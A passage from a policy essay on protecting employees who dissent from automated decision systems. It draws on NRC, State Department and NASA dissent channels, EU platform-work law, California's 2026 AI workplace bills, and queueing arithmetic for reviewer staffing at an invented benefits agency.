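A dissent channel might not have stopped the scheme, because its leaders already had plenty of information. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. A department that leaves unwelcome legal advice in draft for years might also appoint a compliant panel or reject its report. The most useful steps would therefore have been ones that take effect when officials do nothing, such as an automatic hold after a missed deadline. To lift the hold in 2015, a senior official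 would have had to sign a statement that the scheme could go ahead without new legislation, with the lawyers' contrary advice attached. Someone might still have signed, because the government was counting on the savings.

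## Protecting the people who dissent

The caseworker submitted her form about back pay in April. The resulting hold on part of the system gives her manager 50 extra hours of work a month, and the manager knows who caused it. In December the same manager writes her appraisal and marks her down for "teamwork". The mark may be fair. If it is retaliation, she will struggle to prove it, and colleagues who were thinking of submitting a form may decide not to.

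### What happens to dissenters

The worst figures come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In a 2016 survey of people who had filed a differing professional opinion, every respondent reported negative consequences, such as changed duties or exclusion from meetings and career opportunities, according to POGO. In a 2013 survey of people who had used non-concurrence, the process for objecting to drafts, 75% of respondents said they had received a worse performance rating because of it. The NRC's own enforcement office ran the 2013 survey, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014).

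Both figures are less reliable than they look. The groups were small, since staff filed only about three differing professional opinions a year, and both surveys recorded unverified reports of what people believed had happened to them. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, warns that the 100% could come from a single respondent, though more than one dissenter told its author that they had reported harm in the survey.

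People with a grievance may be more likely to answer a survey. Suppose 40 people dissent and half of them suffer for it. If 12 of those 20 respond and only four of the other 20 do, 75% of respondents will have suffered for dissenting. A survey can also understate retaliation. For an assessment, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) surveyed the 12 people who had filed differing opinions and still worked there, and it was pleased with their feedback. The survey excluded anyone who had left because of retaliation.

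A 2015 survey covered NRC employees in general, which avoids the problem of very small groups. Only 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, by the same organization, cites surveys in which only 15% of the workforce would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion.

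Fear can silence people even where retaliation is rare. In the decision rule for the invented agency, the credit for a correct dissent is 1, and so is the blame for following a wrong recommendation. Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a one in ten chance that dissenting will lose her a promotion she values at 20. The expected penalty, Lr, is then 2, which equals the credit she would gain plus the blame she would avoid, so dissent is not worth it for her even if she is certain of the error.

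POGO describes two State Department cases in which an official body confirmed retaliation. In one, Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, had criticised the Australian government in Dissent Channel messages. In 1978 an employment board found that an ambassador had retaliated against him and that he had been pushed into retirement for using the channel. The board removed several poor ratings from his file but did not penalise the ambassador, who stayed in office for another three years.

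In 1994 Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel to object when she approved a visa for the leader of Sinn Féin. The party was tied to the Provisional IRA, which had not yet disarmed. The department's inspector general confirmed the retaliation the following year. Smith, a sister of former President Kennedy, received a formal reprimand and kept her job.

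Not every dissenter suffers retaliation. More than 1,000 staff signed a 2017 message against President Trump's travel ban. Its main author, Bethany Milton, told POGO that she had never felt retaliated against, though she believed that one other person had been. The inspector general did not substantiate the two most recent formal complaints that POGO learned of, from 2014 and 2015.

Retaliation can leave few traces, so an unproven complaint is weak evidence for or against it. Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who filed three differing professional opinions, wrote that managers had left him out of working groups on subjects where he was the agency's expert. He reported to the inspector general that he had been refused a trip, but by his account the inspector general declined to investigate. In a letter to Congress, Nieh (2026) reported that the NRC had no confirmed violations of whistleblower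 protection by its supervisors in fiscal year 2025, which could mean either that no supervisor retaliated or that nobody could prove it.

The State Department and the NRC both prohibit retaliation against people who use their channels, so a written ban is plainly not enough.

### Hiding the dissenter's name

NASA's Safety Reporting System is separate from its process for contested decisions and depends less on managers' good behaviour. An employee or contractor posts a report to an outside company, which removes identifying details before passing it to NASA's safety officials. Investigators may not try to work out who wrote the report, and any who find out by accident must leave the case. The system does not explicitly ban retaliation and relies on anonymity instead.

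People used NASA's reporting system at least 808 times in its first 33 years, or almost 25 times a year. That is about eight times as often as NRC staff filed differing professional opinions. The comparison is loose, because NASA's system takes reports of any safety hazard and the two agencies differ in size.

Removing a name from a report may not hide who made it. If the caseworker reports three refused files, the invented agency's log shows that she handled all three. An outside body could search the log for other refusals in which one month's income was far above the rest, and forward 20 files from 20 different caseworkers, including one of hers, so that any of the 20 could have made the report. This requires an intermediary that can search the agency's records, which costs more than one that only passes reports on. It would not have helped Gallucci, because a report on a subject with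 only one expert practically identifies its author.

Overrides cannot be anonymous, because somebody has to be responsible for the decision on the cleaner's file. Dissent over individual cases therefore has to rely on other protections.

#### Why anonymity suits reporting better than resolution

A reporting mechanism can accept anonymous dissent, because leaders can learn nearly as much from an unsigned warning about arrears as from a signed one. A resolution mechanism requires the dissenter to take part by answering questions, agreeing on what the dispute is about and deciding whether to appeal. POGO found that, for this reason, resolution mechanisms typically do not let dissenters stay anonymous.

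The difference shrinks when other people can check the claim. A panel can run invented applicants through a copy of the system without knowing who first suspected the fault. If an Arkansas nurse objected to the cuts in home care, the panel would find it harder to hear her case anonymously, because her argument would rest on what she had seen in patients' homes.

The NRC lets a dissenter work through a surrogate, who carries questions and answers between her and the panel. POGO found no other resolution mechanism with this option. Using a surrogate slows the process, and he may misunderstand her point. If the panel asks how the caseworker knew that the March pay included arrears, the surrogate has to go back and ask her. He also becomes the person the managers are annoyed with, so he needs protection too and should not report to any of them.

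Secrecy can make retaliation harder to prove. A manager who correctly guesses which caseworker wrote a report can punish her and then truthfully say that nobody told him who wrote it. The intermediary should keep a sealed, dated record of the caseworker's identity and open it only at her request.

### Immunity for earlier mistakes

Anonymity won't protect a caseworker who has accepted some of the wrong refusals herself, once a panel looks up who handled the affected files.

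American aviation offers limited immunity to people in a similar position. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents, and the regulator may still find that a violation took place. In effect, the regulator gives up some penalties in return for information it would not otherwise get.

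The benefits agency could promise not to discipline a caseworker for having accepted wrong recommendations of the kind she later reports. The promise should not cover anyone who knowingly entered false figures. A ten-day reporting deadline would suit a pilot who strayed from her assigned altitude, but a caseworker can't recognise a pattern until she has seen several cases. Some careless work would go unpunished, but in this example the agency would learn about 400 wrong recommendations a year.

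### Who has to prove the reason

If the agency dismisses the caseworker, she would ordinarily have to prove that it did so because of her dissent, but the evidence is in the agency's files and her manager's memory. Under a reversed burden of proof, she first has to show facts that suggest a link, such as five years of good appraisals followed by dismissal two months after her form. The agency then has to prove that it had another reason, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

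This will sometimes punish an innocent employer that kept poor records. A caseworker who expects to lose her job could also submit a dissent to make herself harder to dismiss. The agency can protect itself by recording concerns about her work when they arise, because a warning dated before the dissent is good evidence that the dismissal had another reason.

Reversing the burden of proof does little for someone who has lost one mark on an appraisal, since few people will go to court over that. Joseph Cassidy, the diplomat who challenged the embassy's strategy in Iraq, told POGO that the subjective way the State Department judges its staff leaves room for "stealthy retaliation". The department also dismisses diplomats who are not promoted in time, so a slightly worse rating can end a career.

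### Checking later personnel decisions

An organisation can look for this kind of retaliation before it does lasting damage. It could have someone outside the management chain review every personnel decision about a dissenter for two years. But if managers had to send only those decisions for review, they would learn who the dissenters were.

The invented agency is small enough for the reviewer to check personnel decisions about every caseworker. If each of its 50 caseworkers receives three a year, such as an appraisal, an assignment and a decision about training, she has 150 to read. At 20 minutes each, that takes 50 hours a year. She would know who had dissented and could read those files more closely. She should be able to block a decision until the manager justifies it convincingly. Purcell's poor ratings came off his file only after he had retired, and a reviewer might have caught them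 earlier.

The review takes some freedom away from managers and may lead them to avoid justified criticism of a difficult employee. A larger organisation would have to check a sample of decisions. The reviewer may also find each decision reasonable even though dissenters as a group are doing worse than their colleagues. Detecting that pattern requires a statistical comparison.

A human resources office is a poor choice to review retaliation complaints because it may have helped carry out the decision in dispute. Five of the nine places the NRC suggests to staff who allege retaliation are inside the agency. In 2018 an internal study found that the agency's handling of these complaints was "ad hoc", according to POGO. Utility Dive names the study's author as Renee Pedersen, who had managed both of the NRC's dissent programmes.

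An inspector general is more independent but can send the complaint back to the managers it concerns. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the inspector general went further and referred an engineer, Lawrence Criscione, for criminal prosecution. Criscione had sent several congressional offices an unclassified report about the danger to a reactor downstream from a large dam, and his superiors had asked the inspector general to investigate him. The prosecutor declined to bring a case, and Criscione was still at the agency when the Project On Government Oversight published its report.

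### Awards

Awards are the least expensive of these measures. NASA's engineering directorate reserves its highest award, which includes cash, for people who dissent to protect the integrity of the engineering. State Department dissenters can also win an award, but from the diplomats' association rather than their employer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The NRC Differing Professional Opinions Program* (1999), as revised in 2004, lists recognising dissenters who have contributed significantly to the agency's work among its aims.

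The decision rule suggests that awards are too rare to make up for retaliation. Suppose that one correct dissent in 20 wins an award worth 5, which raises the expected credit for a correct dissent from 1 to 1.25. The caseworker will then dissent if she thinks the recommendation has at least a 59% chance of being wrong, down from 62.5% without the award. If managers also penalise correct dissent by 0.5, the threshold rises to 67%, so she is less willing to dissent than she was with neither the award nor the penalty.

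An award for being right doesn't help someone who dissented in good faith but was mistaken, and the fear of being mistaken was the largest deterrent in the original example. The agency could occasionally honour a dissent that turned out to be wrong but exposed a confusing rule. It should also ask winners before publishing their names.

### European law

The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), mainly covers people who get work through companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, but it also protects the staff who oversee automated decisions about those workers. Article 10(2) requires platforms to have enough of these staff, with the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override decisions. It protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" for doing this job.

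That wording seems broad enough to include the bad appraisals and missed meetings that NRC staff complained about, but it protects only people whose job is to oversee platforms' decisions about platform workers. It covers a supervisor with that job at a delivery company who reverses the suspension of a courier's account, but not a caseworker who reverses a refusal of housing support.

Article 22 requires governments to protect couriers and their representatives from adverse treatment after they complain to the platform or bring a legal case to enforce the directive. Article 23 prohibits dismissing couriers for exercising their rights under the directive. A courier who thinks she was dismissed for this can demand the reasons in writing. If she then shows a court facts that point to retaliation, the platform must prove that it had other grounds.

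The directive reverses the burden of proof only for dismissal, termination of a contract and equivalent actions. A courier who gets worse assignments after complaining can rely on Article 22, but the directive does not reverse the burden for her. It also does not expressly reverse it for the supervisor whom Article 10(2) protects. Governments need not reverse the burden in proceedings where the court investigates the facts itself.

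Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on EUobserver's count. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the directive's requirements. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November. After the deadline, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that most governments had not notified the Commission of any measures, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). A directive binds governments, so a worker in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce it against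 a private company yet.

The EU's AI Act covers many more systems, including some that assess claims for public benefits. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can disregard, override or reverse the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Both articles resemble Article 10(2), but they lack its protection from dismissal and other adverse treatment. In 2026, the EU delayed the date these duties take effect.

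The EU Whistleblower Directive fills part of that gap. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe the report was true, and it reverses the burden of proof when they suffer any form of detriment. A caseworker who reported that her agency had broken the AI Act might qualify once the relevant duties apply, but she would not qualify if she thought the system was lawful but unfair. Governments were slow to implement this directive too, and Human Rights Watch notes that the EU's court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for the delay.

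### The gap in American federal law

American law protects people who report law-breaking better than people who disagree with a policy. POGO gives the example of an Energy Department employee who opposes closing a programme that detects nuclear explosions. The law protects her if her objection counts as disclosing a danger to public safety, but it may not if her objection counts only as joining a policy debate.

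Her best argument might rest on a different clause, which protects federal employees who use a complaint or grievance right that a law, rule or regulation gives them. A dissent channel could count as such a right, but the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' retaliation claims, told POGO that this reading was "untested". If the clause does not apply, the dissenter can rely only on her agency's policy. POGO warned in 2020 that nothing could then compel the agency to act, even if an inspector general confirmed the retaliation.

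The gap also affects the penalty for retaliation. A 2017 law requires discipline for officials who retaliate against legally protected whistleblowers. POGO wanted Congress to bring policy dissent clearly under the same protection, so that officials who retaliate against dissenters would also face mandatory discipline. An ambassador in Smith's position might then face more than a reprimand.

### California's three bills

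On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom acted on three California bills about employees and automated systems.

| Bill | Main rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | Health facilities must take reasonable steps to let licensed staff use independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care | Signed, effective 1 January 2027 |
| AB 2575 | Employers may not retaliate against patient-care workers for using their professional judgement | Vetoed |
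| SB 947 | Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee | Signed, effective 1 July 2027 |

AB 1979 requires hospitals to preserve a nurse's judgement, but the protection she would need when she disagrees with an algorithm did not become law, as Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out. Licensing boards can act against physicians who break AB 1979, and can seek an injunction if a breach amounts to unlicensed practice, according to the law firm Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). Those powers are poorly suited to helping a nurse whose manager has given her worse shifts for disagreeing.

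Under the bill, as CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026) summarises it, she could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who would have had to enforce the ban on retaliation. An earlier version covered retaliation "based solely on" a worker's override of the system or reliance on it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The word "solely" would have weakened the protection, since an employer could defend itself by finding a second reason, such as lateness. Protecting reliance as well as overrides was sensible, because punishing nurses who follow the software would push them into needless overrides.

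AB 2575 would also have prevented a company that built or deployed the system from escaping liability for harm to a patient by arguing that a nurse should have overridden it. This would have made it harder for employers and suppliers to use employees as what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Newsom praised the bill's aims in his veto message and urged legislators to return to them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026).

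SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", concerns software that evaluates employees. An employer who relies "primarily" on such software to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the output, using the underlying data or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer cannot use it. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law does not define "primarily relies".

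Public employers are covered too. Suppose the invented agency were in California, and its software recommended dismissing the caseworker because she followed too few recommendations. The agency could not dismiss her based on that output alone. If it relied mainly on the output, a reviewer would have to look at the evidence behind it and might discover that she had been right about arrears. But the review would not apply if a manager who resented her dissent dismissed her without using software.

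SB 947 prohibits retaliation only against employees who assert their rights under that law. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $500 per violation, which is unlikely to worry a large employer, although courts can grant other relief. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered evaluations, promotions and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. NRC dissenters say they suffered in those areas. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reported that a handful of other states are preparing similar laws.

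### Unions and works councils

A collective agreement can protect dissent that the law does not. The benefits agency and its union could agree that "no employee shall suffer any disadvantage because of an honest override or dissent, whether or not it proves correct." This clause would cover policy disagreements and small penalties, and an arbitrator could enforce it. At the NRC, union members can already take a retaliation claim through a negotiated grievance procedure, which may end in arbitration.

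The union can also act as the surrogate. If ten caseworkers tell their representative about back pay, she can submit one dissent for all of them, and no manager learns who spoke first. National Nurses United played a similar role in politics by campaigning for AB 2575 on behalf of nurses who wanted to override AI without fear of retaliation.

Works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in many European companies, can raise objections before anyone has to override an automated decision. Article 13 of the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce an automated system or substantially change its use. The representatives can choose an expert to assist them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. A benefits agency could adopt the same rule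 voluntarily. An expert who asked to see how the system handled irregular income might have found the arrears problem before the cleaner applied.

Representatives have their own priorities and may put pay ahead of a fault that affects claimants. SB 947 does not apply to workers whose collective agreement explicitly waives it and meets certain other conditions, so a union could also trade the human review for something its members value more.

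The supplier's engineer works for a different employer, so the agency's collective agreement would not protect her. The Energy Department has this problem on a large scale. It has more than 95,000 contractor personnel and 14,000 employees of its own, and its contractors have a documented history of retaliation. The purchasing agency can ban retaliation in its contract with the supplier, set a financial penalty for violations, and reserve the right to inspect the personnel file of any engineer who complains. The supplier may charge more for these terms.

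## Keeping the channel outside the drive for efficiency

Suppose the caseworker's December appraisal was fair, nobody has retaliated against her, and the invented agency now has to save money. The finance director asks every unit to cut its staff by a fifth, which leaves the equivalent of 1.6 second reviewers instead of two. Panels get weeks instead of months, and a dissent that somebody rates as minor no longer reaches a panel. The hours a caseworker spends on a dissent count as hours in which she closed no files. A year later, few dissents have succeeded, and the finance director asks why the agency pays for the channel.

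Each of these decisions looks reasonable, and the channel still exists on paper. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), which offers a framework rather than new data, warns that an organisation can keep human oversight in name while its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to examine what a machine recommends. The defence against this is to insulate the channel with rules that stop those responsible for speed and cost from controlling it.

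### The revision at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shortened both of its dissent processes, non-concurrence for drafts and the differing professional opinion for adopted positions. NRC's *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), a report to Congress, had proposed longer time limits eight months earlier.

| Process | Before | Plan of July 2025 | Revision of March 2026 |
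|---|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 business days on average | 20 days | 11–15 business days |
| Differing professional opinion | Target of 135 business days | 30 days | 11–21 business days |

The old figures are not quite comparable, because 59 days was an average and 135 days was a target that the agency often missed.

Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, gave its reasons in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff use the two processes at most about ten times a year, out of thousands of decisions, but each use can slow a project considerably. King said the agency had been slow to settle these disputes and that many were "not all that safety significant".

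The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which aims to speed up the deployment of new reactors, had also required the agency to assess changes that would keep a dissent's effect on decisions and schedules "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". That section of the act set no time limits for dissents. An executive order of May 2025 then pushed the agency towards efficiency more generally.

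Part of the saving comes from letting reviewers work on a dissent full time instead of fitting it around their ordinary jobs. They could then finish much sooner without taking less care. A review that needs six days' work takes 60 days if the reviewer can give it a tenth of her time, and six if she does nothing else. The staffing cost need not be high. Even if every case occupied three people for the full 21 days, ten cases a year would take 630 working days, about the work of three employees.

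The agency also checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue and uses a new tool to rank each dissent by its significance for safety. Under the 2025 plan, dissents of high significance move to other processes and those of medium significance get further review. Staff document those of low significance and close them with no further action.

Lutz and Cole (2025) support the low-significance rule in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, which draws on a workshop and interviews with former NRC officials, including five former commissioners. They recommend matching the effort spent on a dissent to its significance. Their model is a procedure that lets inspectors drop very minor questions. The inspector records why and can return to the question if new information arises. Lutz and Cole write for a group that wants faster licensing, but their participants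 also valued the dissent processes. One said, "I shudder to think about what would happen" without the differing professional opinion.

A former commissioner at the workshop remarked that "risk is in the eye of the beholder", which points to a weakness in any such ranking. Engineers often disagree about how dangerous something is, and when a dissent is about that question, whoever rates the dissent as minor has settled the dispute before anyone investigates.

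The only results reported so far appear to come from two pilots. Both were non-concurrences, and they took an average of 7.5 business days. King said the changes would not make reviews less thorough, but the published figure measures only speed. The agency had not reported a pilot of the longer process for adopted positions.

The revision itself seems to have drawn little public criticism, so the concerns are mostly about the conditions in which it takes effect. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Crowell described those leaving as the most senior and experienced, and that the White House has proposed cutting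 nearly 200 more posts. Senior, experienced staff are the people best able to spot a technical mistake and to review a colleague's claim to have found one.

The commission's own independence is also in doubt. ProPublica reported that President Trump fired one of its members, Christopher Hanson, in 2025 after Hanson spoke about the importance of that independence. At a meeting in Idaho, a man named Cohen told people to assume that the commission would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". The Energy Department later made him its chief counsel for nuclear policy. A dissent panel inside such an agency can be only as independent as the agency allows.

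### When few dissents succeed

The 2025 plan also called for ending appeals. By the NRC's count, staff had submitted 63 differing professional opinions since 2008 and appealed 25 of the decisions. One appeal had changed the outcome. The agency concluded that appeals, which could add 92 business days, were not worth the resources they used. It is unclear whether the final revision abolished them. NRC's *Values*, a web page dated two days before the revision, still listed both an appeal and a panel as available to employees. Nuclear News mentions neither in its account of the new process.

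Those numbers are a poor argument for abolition. Staff appealed about three times every two years, so abolition would save little. Twenty-five cases are also too few to estimate the long-run success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be as high as 20%. An appeal can be useful without changing the outcome, as the 2019 appeal about reactor fuel was. Managers may also take more care over a first decision if they know a superior could read it.

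A low success rate can even be a sign that an organisation handles disagreement well. Suppose that staff at the invented agency raise 100 disagreements and are right in 60 of them. Managers concede 55 of those 60 in conversation. The other 45 disagreements go to the formal channel, where only the five in which staff are right succeed. The channel's success rate is then 11%, even though staff prevailed every time they were right. Managers may have conceded so readily because the channel existed. If the agency closes it because of the 11% success rate, managers could stop making some of those 55 concessions.

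The NRC's enforcement office, which ran both processes, had already considered how to judge them. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, gathered more than 400 concerns from documents and from interviews, including some with the agency's top managers, power companies and a group critical of the industry. The project found wide agreement that the number of cases does not measure effectiveness, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. The agency would have kept the processes even if no dissent had ever changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal answer.

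The people Harrison interviewed already wanted the effort spent on a dissent to fit its importance, which is the principle behind the 2026 revision. But they wanted the agency to simplify how it handles a dissent after submission, without making it harder to submit one. Harrison rejected the narrower approach of the Federal Aviation Administration, which limits non-concurrence to serious operational or legal concerns and flaws in the process.

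### A fifth fewer reviewers

At the invented agency, a second reviewer examines each of the 4,850 overrides that caseworkers make in a year. At 30 minutes each, the reviews take 2,425 hours. Two reviewers with 1,600 hours each are therefore busy 76% of the time, and a finance director could easily see the other 24% as waste. Reducing the two posts to 1.6 would raise that figure to 95%.

The spare time is what keeps the answers quick. Overrides arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others, so a busy reviewer usually has a pile of cases waiting. In the simplest queueing model, each reviewer has her own queue, cases arrive at random, and review times vary around an average of s. If ρ is the share of her time that she is busy, the average time from a case's arrival to her answer is

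T = s / (1 − ρ)

| Reviewers' posts | Share of time busy | Average time to an answer | Answers that take more than two working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 2.1 working hours | Under 0.1% |
| 1.6 | 95% | 9.5 working hours | 21% |
| 1.5 | 101% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Cutting the posts by a fifth makes the average answer take about 4.6 times as long, or 9.5 hours. If the agency's deadline is two working days, about one answer in five will now miss it. The cut saves 640 hours of work, but if the system's recommendation stands by default when a review is late, the overrides produce a net gain of 984 correct decisions a year instead of 1,230.

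The remaining reviewers also have almost no spare capacity. Two full posts could absorb a 32% rise in overrides, whereas 1.6 posts could absorb less than 6%. If the system develops a new fault and caseworkers start catching it, the channel will develop a backlog when the agency most needs it.

Real offices could shorten the waits by sharing one queue between reviewers or paying overtime. But waits also grew at the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) recount in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that the commission's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold in the 1960s while its staff grew by half. The average wait for a construction licence rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Public opposition was growing too, so the staff shortage may explain only part of the delay.

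A manager could hide the effect of the cut by asking reviewers to spend 24 minutes on each case. The 1.6 posts would then be busy 76% of the time again, and answers would come as quickly as before. If the hurried reviewers upheld 30% of the mistaken overrides instead of 20%, the agency would make 285 more wrong decisions a year, and a report on waiting times would not show them.

### The case for independence

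Economists have a reason to want a manager to work with people who do not share her preferences. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models an organization in which one person chooses a project and another carries it out. Each has a favourite project, and the second person works harder on a project he believes in.

An invented example shows how this constrains the manager's choice. A manager gains 10 if a project succeeds, plus another 3 if it is her favourite. With willing staff, her favourite has a 50% chance of success and the alternative has a 60% chance. Her favourite is worth 0.5 × 13, or 6.5, to her and the alternative is worth 6, so she picks the worse project. Now suppose her staff do not share her taste, and their half-hearted work lowers her favourite's chance to 40%. It is now worth only 5.2 to her, so she picks the better project. Disagreement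 also has a drawback in the model, because reluctant staff may hold back even when the manager has chosen well.

An automated decision system removes this check. The software applies the arrears rule to all 400 applicants whether or not anyone believes in it, so a manager who likes the rule loses nothing by ignoring the evidence. A dissent panel can restore some of the pressure to heed that evidence by making her persuade people who do not share her view. Someone else must choose the panel, because she would choose people who agree with her. This argument applies the model to reviewers who judge a decision, although the model concerns staff who carry one out, and it does not show how large the benefit would be.

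In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux starts from evidence that the people who oversee AI may lack competence or have harmful incentives. Democracies have long designed institutions on the assumption that officials will sometimes fail, and he proposes principles for overseeing AI on the same assumption. On this view, the agency should not rely on an operations manager to judge dissents about her own system fairly, however honest she is.

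Laux's argument also applies to the reviewers, since an insulated reviewer can be lazy or can encourage pointless dissents to justify her post. So the channel's staff should give written reasons and serve fixed terms, and a colleague should repeat a random 5% of their reviews. At the invented agency, that is about 243 reviews and 121 hours a year. Laux's argument is about principles, and nobody has shown that designs based on distrust produce better decisions. Each extra check also takes time, and at some point the agency has to trust someone's work without checking it.

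### Money, managers and working time

A separate budget stops the operations manager from taking the channel's posts when she needs savings. The agency could fund enough posts to keep reviewers no more than 80% busy, since a fixed sum would be easy to defend at first but would look wrong as soon as the workload changed. This means 1.9 posts for 4,850 overrides and 2.3 for 6,000. The drawback is that managers cannot move the money elsewhere in an emergency. Reviewers could use quiet hours to check samples of old decisions, as long as they drop that work when new cases come in.

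The head of the channel should report to the agency's board or its audit committee rather than to operations, so that the person whose schedule a dissent delays does not decide how long anyone may spend on it. A separate office alone is not enough. The NRC's enforcement office ran the dissent processes in 2018, but the executive director for operations explained the new limits in 2026. Because staff who work apart from operations may lose touch with how caseworkers do the job, some of them should come from casework and later return to it.

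Caseworkers need protected time too. Each makes about 97 overrides a year at 20 minutes each, which adds up to 32 hours, or the time needed for 39 ordinary files. A system-level dissent that takes ten hours uses the time for another 12 files. If a caseworker's target stays at 2,000 files, she has to work evenings or accept a worse appraisal. The agency can subtract the time she spends on overrides and dissents from the hours it uses to calculate her target. Its recorded output will fall somewhat, and a few people will pad their time sheets. A flat reduction for everyone would be simpler, but it would benefit people who never dissent just as much.

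The agency should also ban adherence targets, which can limit how many errors staff can correct, and keep dissent records out of appraisals. Managers then lose an easy way to spot a caseworker who overrides carelessly. The second reviewer can instead tell a caseworker privately why her overrides keep failing and arrange training. If the problem continues, a manager can judge the quality of a sample of her decisions, including both overrides and acceptances.

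### Who decides that a dissent is minor

No agency can give every dissent a full panel, so someone has to rank them. Ranking by cost favours complaints that are cheap to investigate. Ranking by the single case alone is just as misleading. The cleaner's refusal concerns one person and a modest sum, and someone has to ask how many other people have arrears to discover that the same problem produces 400 wrong recommendations a year.

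The duty specialist should therefore estimate how many people a fault could affect, how badly it would hurt them, and how likely the dissent is to be right, because even a dissent that is probably mistaken can deserve an investigation. Suppose he thinks the caseworker has only a 10% chance of being right about arrears. If she is right, her colleagues will miss 240 of the 400 errors each year, so without an investigation he should expect an average of 24 wrongful refusals a year. A panel that took 120 hours would spend five hours for each of those refusals.

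These estimates will often be rough. Longstreth and colleagues recall that Congress's auditors welcomed the NRC's use of risk calculations but warned against making them the "sole or primary basis for regulatory decisions", because the data were limited. The dissenter should be able to challenge the rating once, and someone who did not make the rating should hear the challenge. When a second person reports the same fault, the specialist should reopen the first dissent and rate the two together.

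The agency should also have an outsider reread a random sample of the dissents it closed as minor. Suppose it closes 70 this way in a year and has rated seven of them wrongly. Rereading ten gives about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the seven, and rereading 20 raises the chance to more than nine in ten. At two hours each, 20 take 40 hours, which is a small amount of time for finding out whether the agency has started to rate dissents as minor because they are inconvenient.

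#### Software that sorts dissents

A manager with a full inbox will be tempted to let software sort it. The NRC lists issue screening as a possible future use of generative AI in its inspections, though not for dissents. At the benefits agency, staff closed the first complaints about back pay as minor, so a program trained on earlier ratings would close the next ones too. The channel would then apply one mistake to every case, which is the weakness it exists to correct.

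Software can still help by grouping dissents that describe the same fault, finding similar files and moving urgent messages up the list. It should not close a dissent, lower its rank or reject it as a duplicate. A new complaint about back pay may look identical to one a panel rejected last year, but the supplier may have changed the decision software since then. This limit means a person has to read every message, but at ten minutes each, 100 messages take less than 17 hours.

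### Who may change the rules

These protections only work if the operations manager cannot repeal them. The NRC's 2023 rules overrode any conflicting procedure in a regional or headquarters office, so a busy office could not write itself a shorter process. But the rules did not bind the agency's leaders. Under the 2025 plan, the NRC made its changes through interim policies and left updating the formal rules for later.

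The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, another independent body at the same agency, has kept the functions that Congress put into law, but the agency can cut the others by rule. Congress established the committee in 1957, and the 2025 executive order told the NRC to reduce it to the minimum that the law requires. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* reports that the agency published a rule to do so in November 2026. The committee would lose several kinds of review and its authority to recommend new regulations and receive a response within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive first.

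The committee's chairman supported the change, and some of the committee's reviews may well have had little value. The agency put the savings at about $390,000 a year. The lesson for designers is that a dissent channel's most important powers should not depend on the goodwill of the people it can embarrass.

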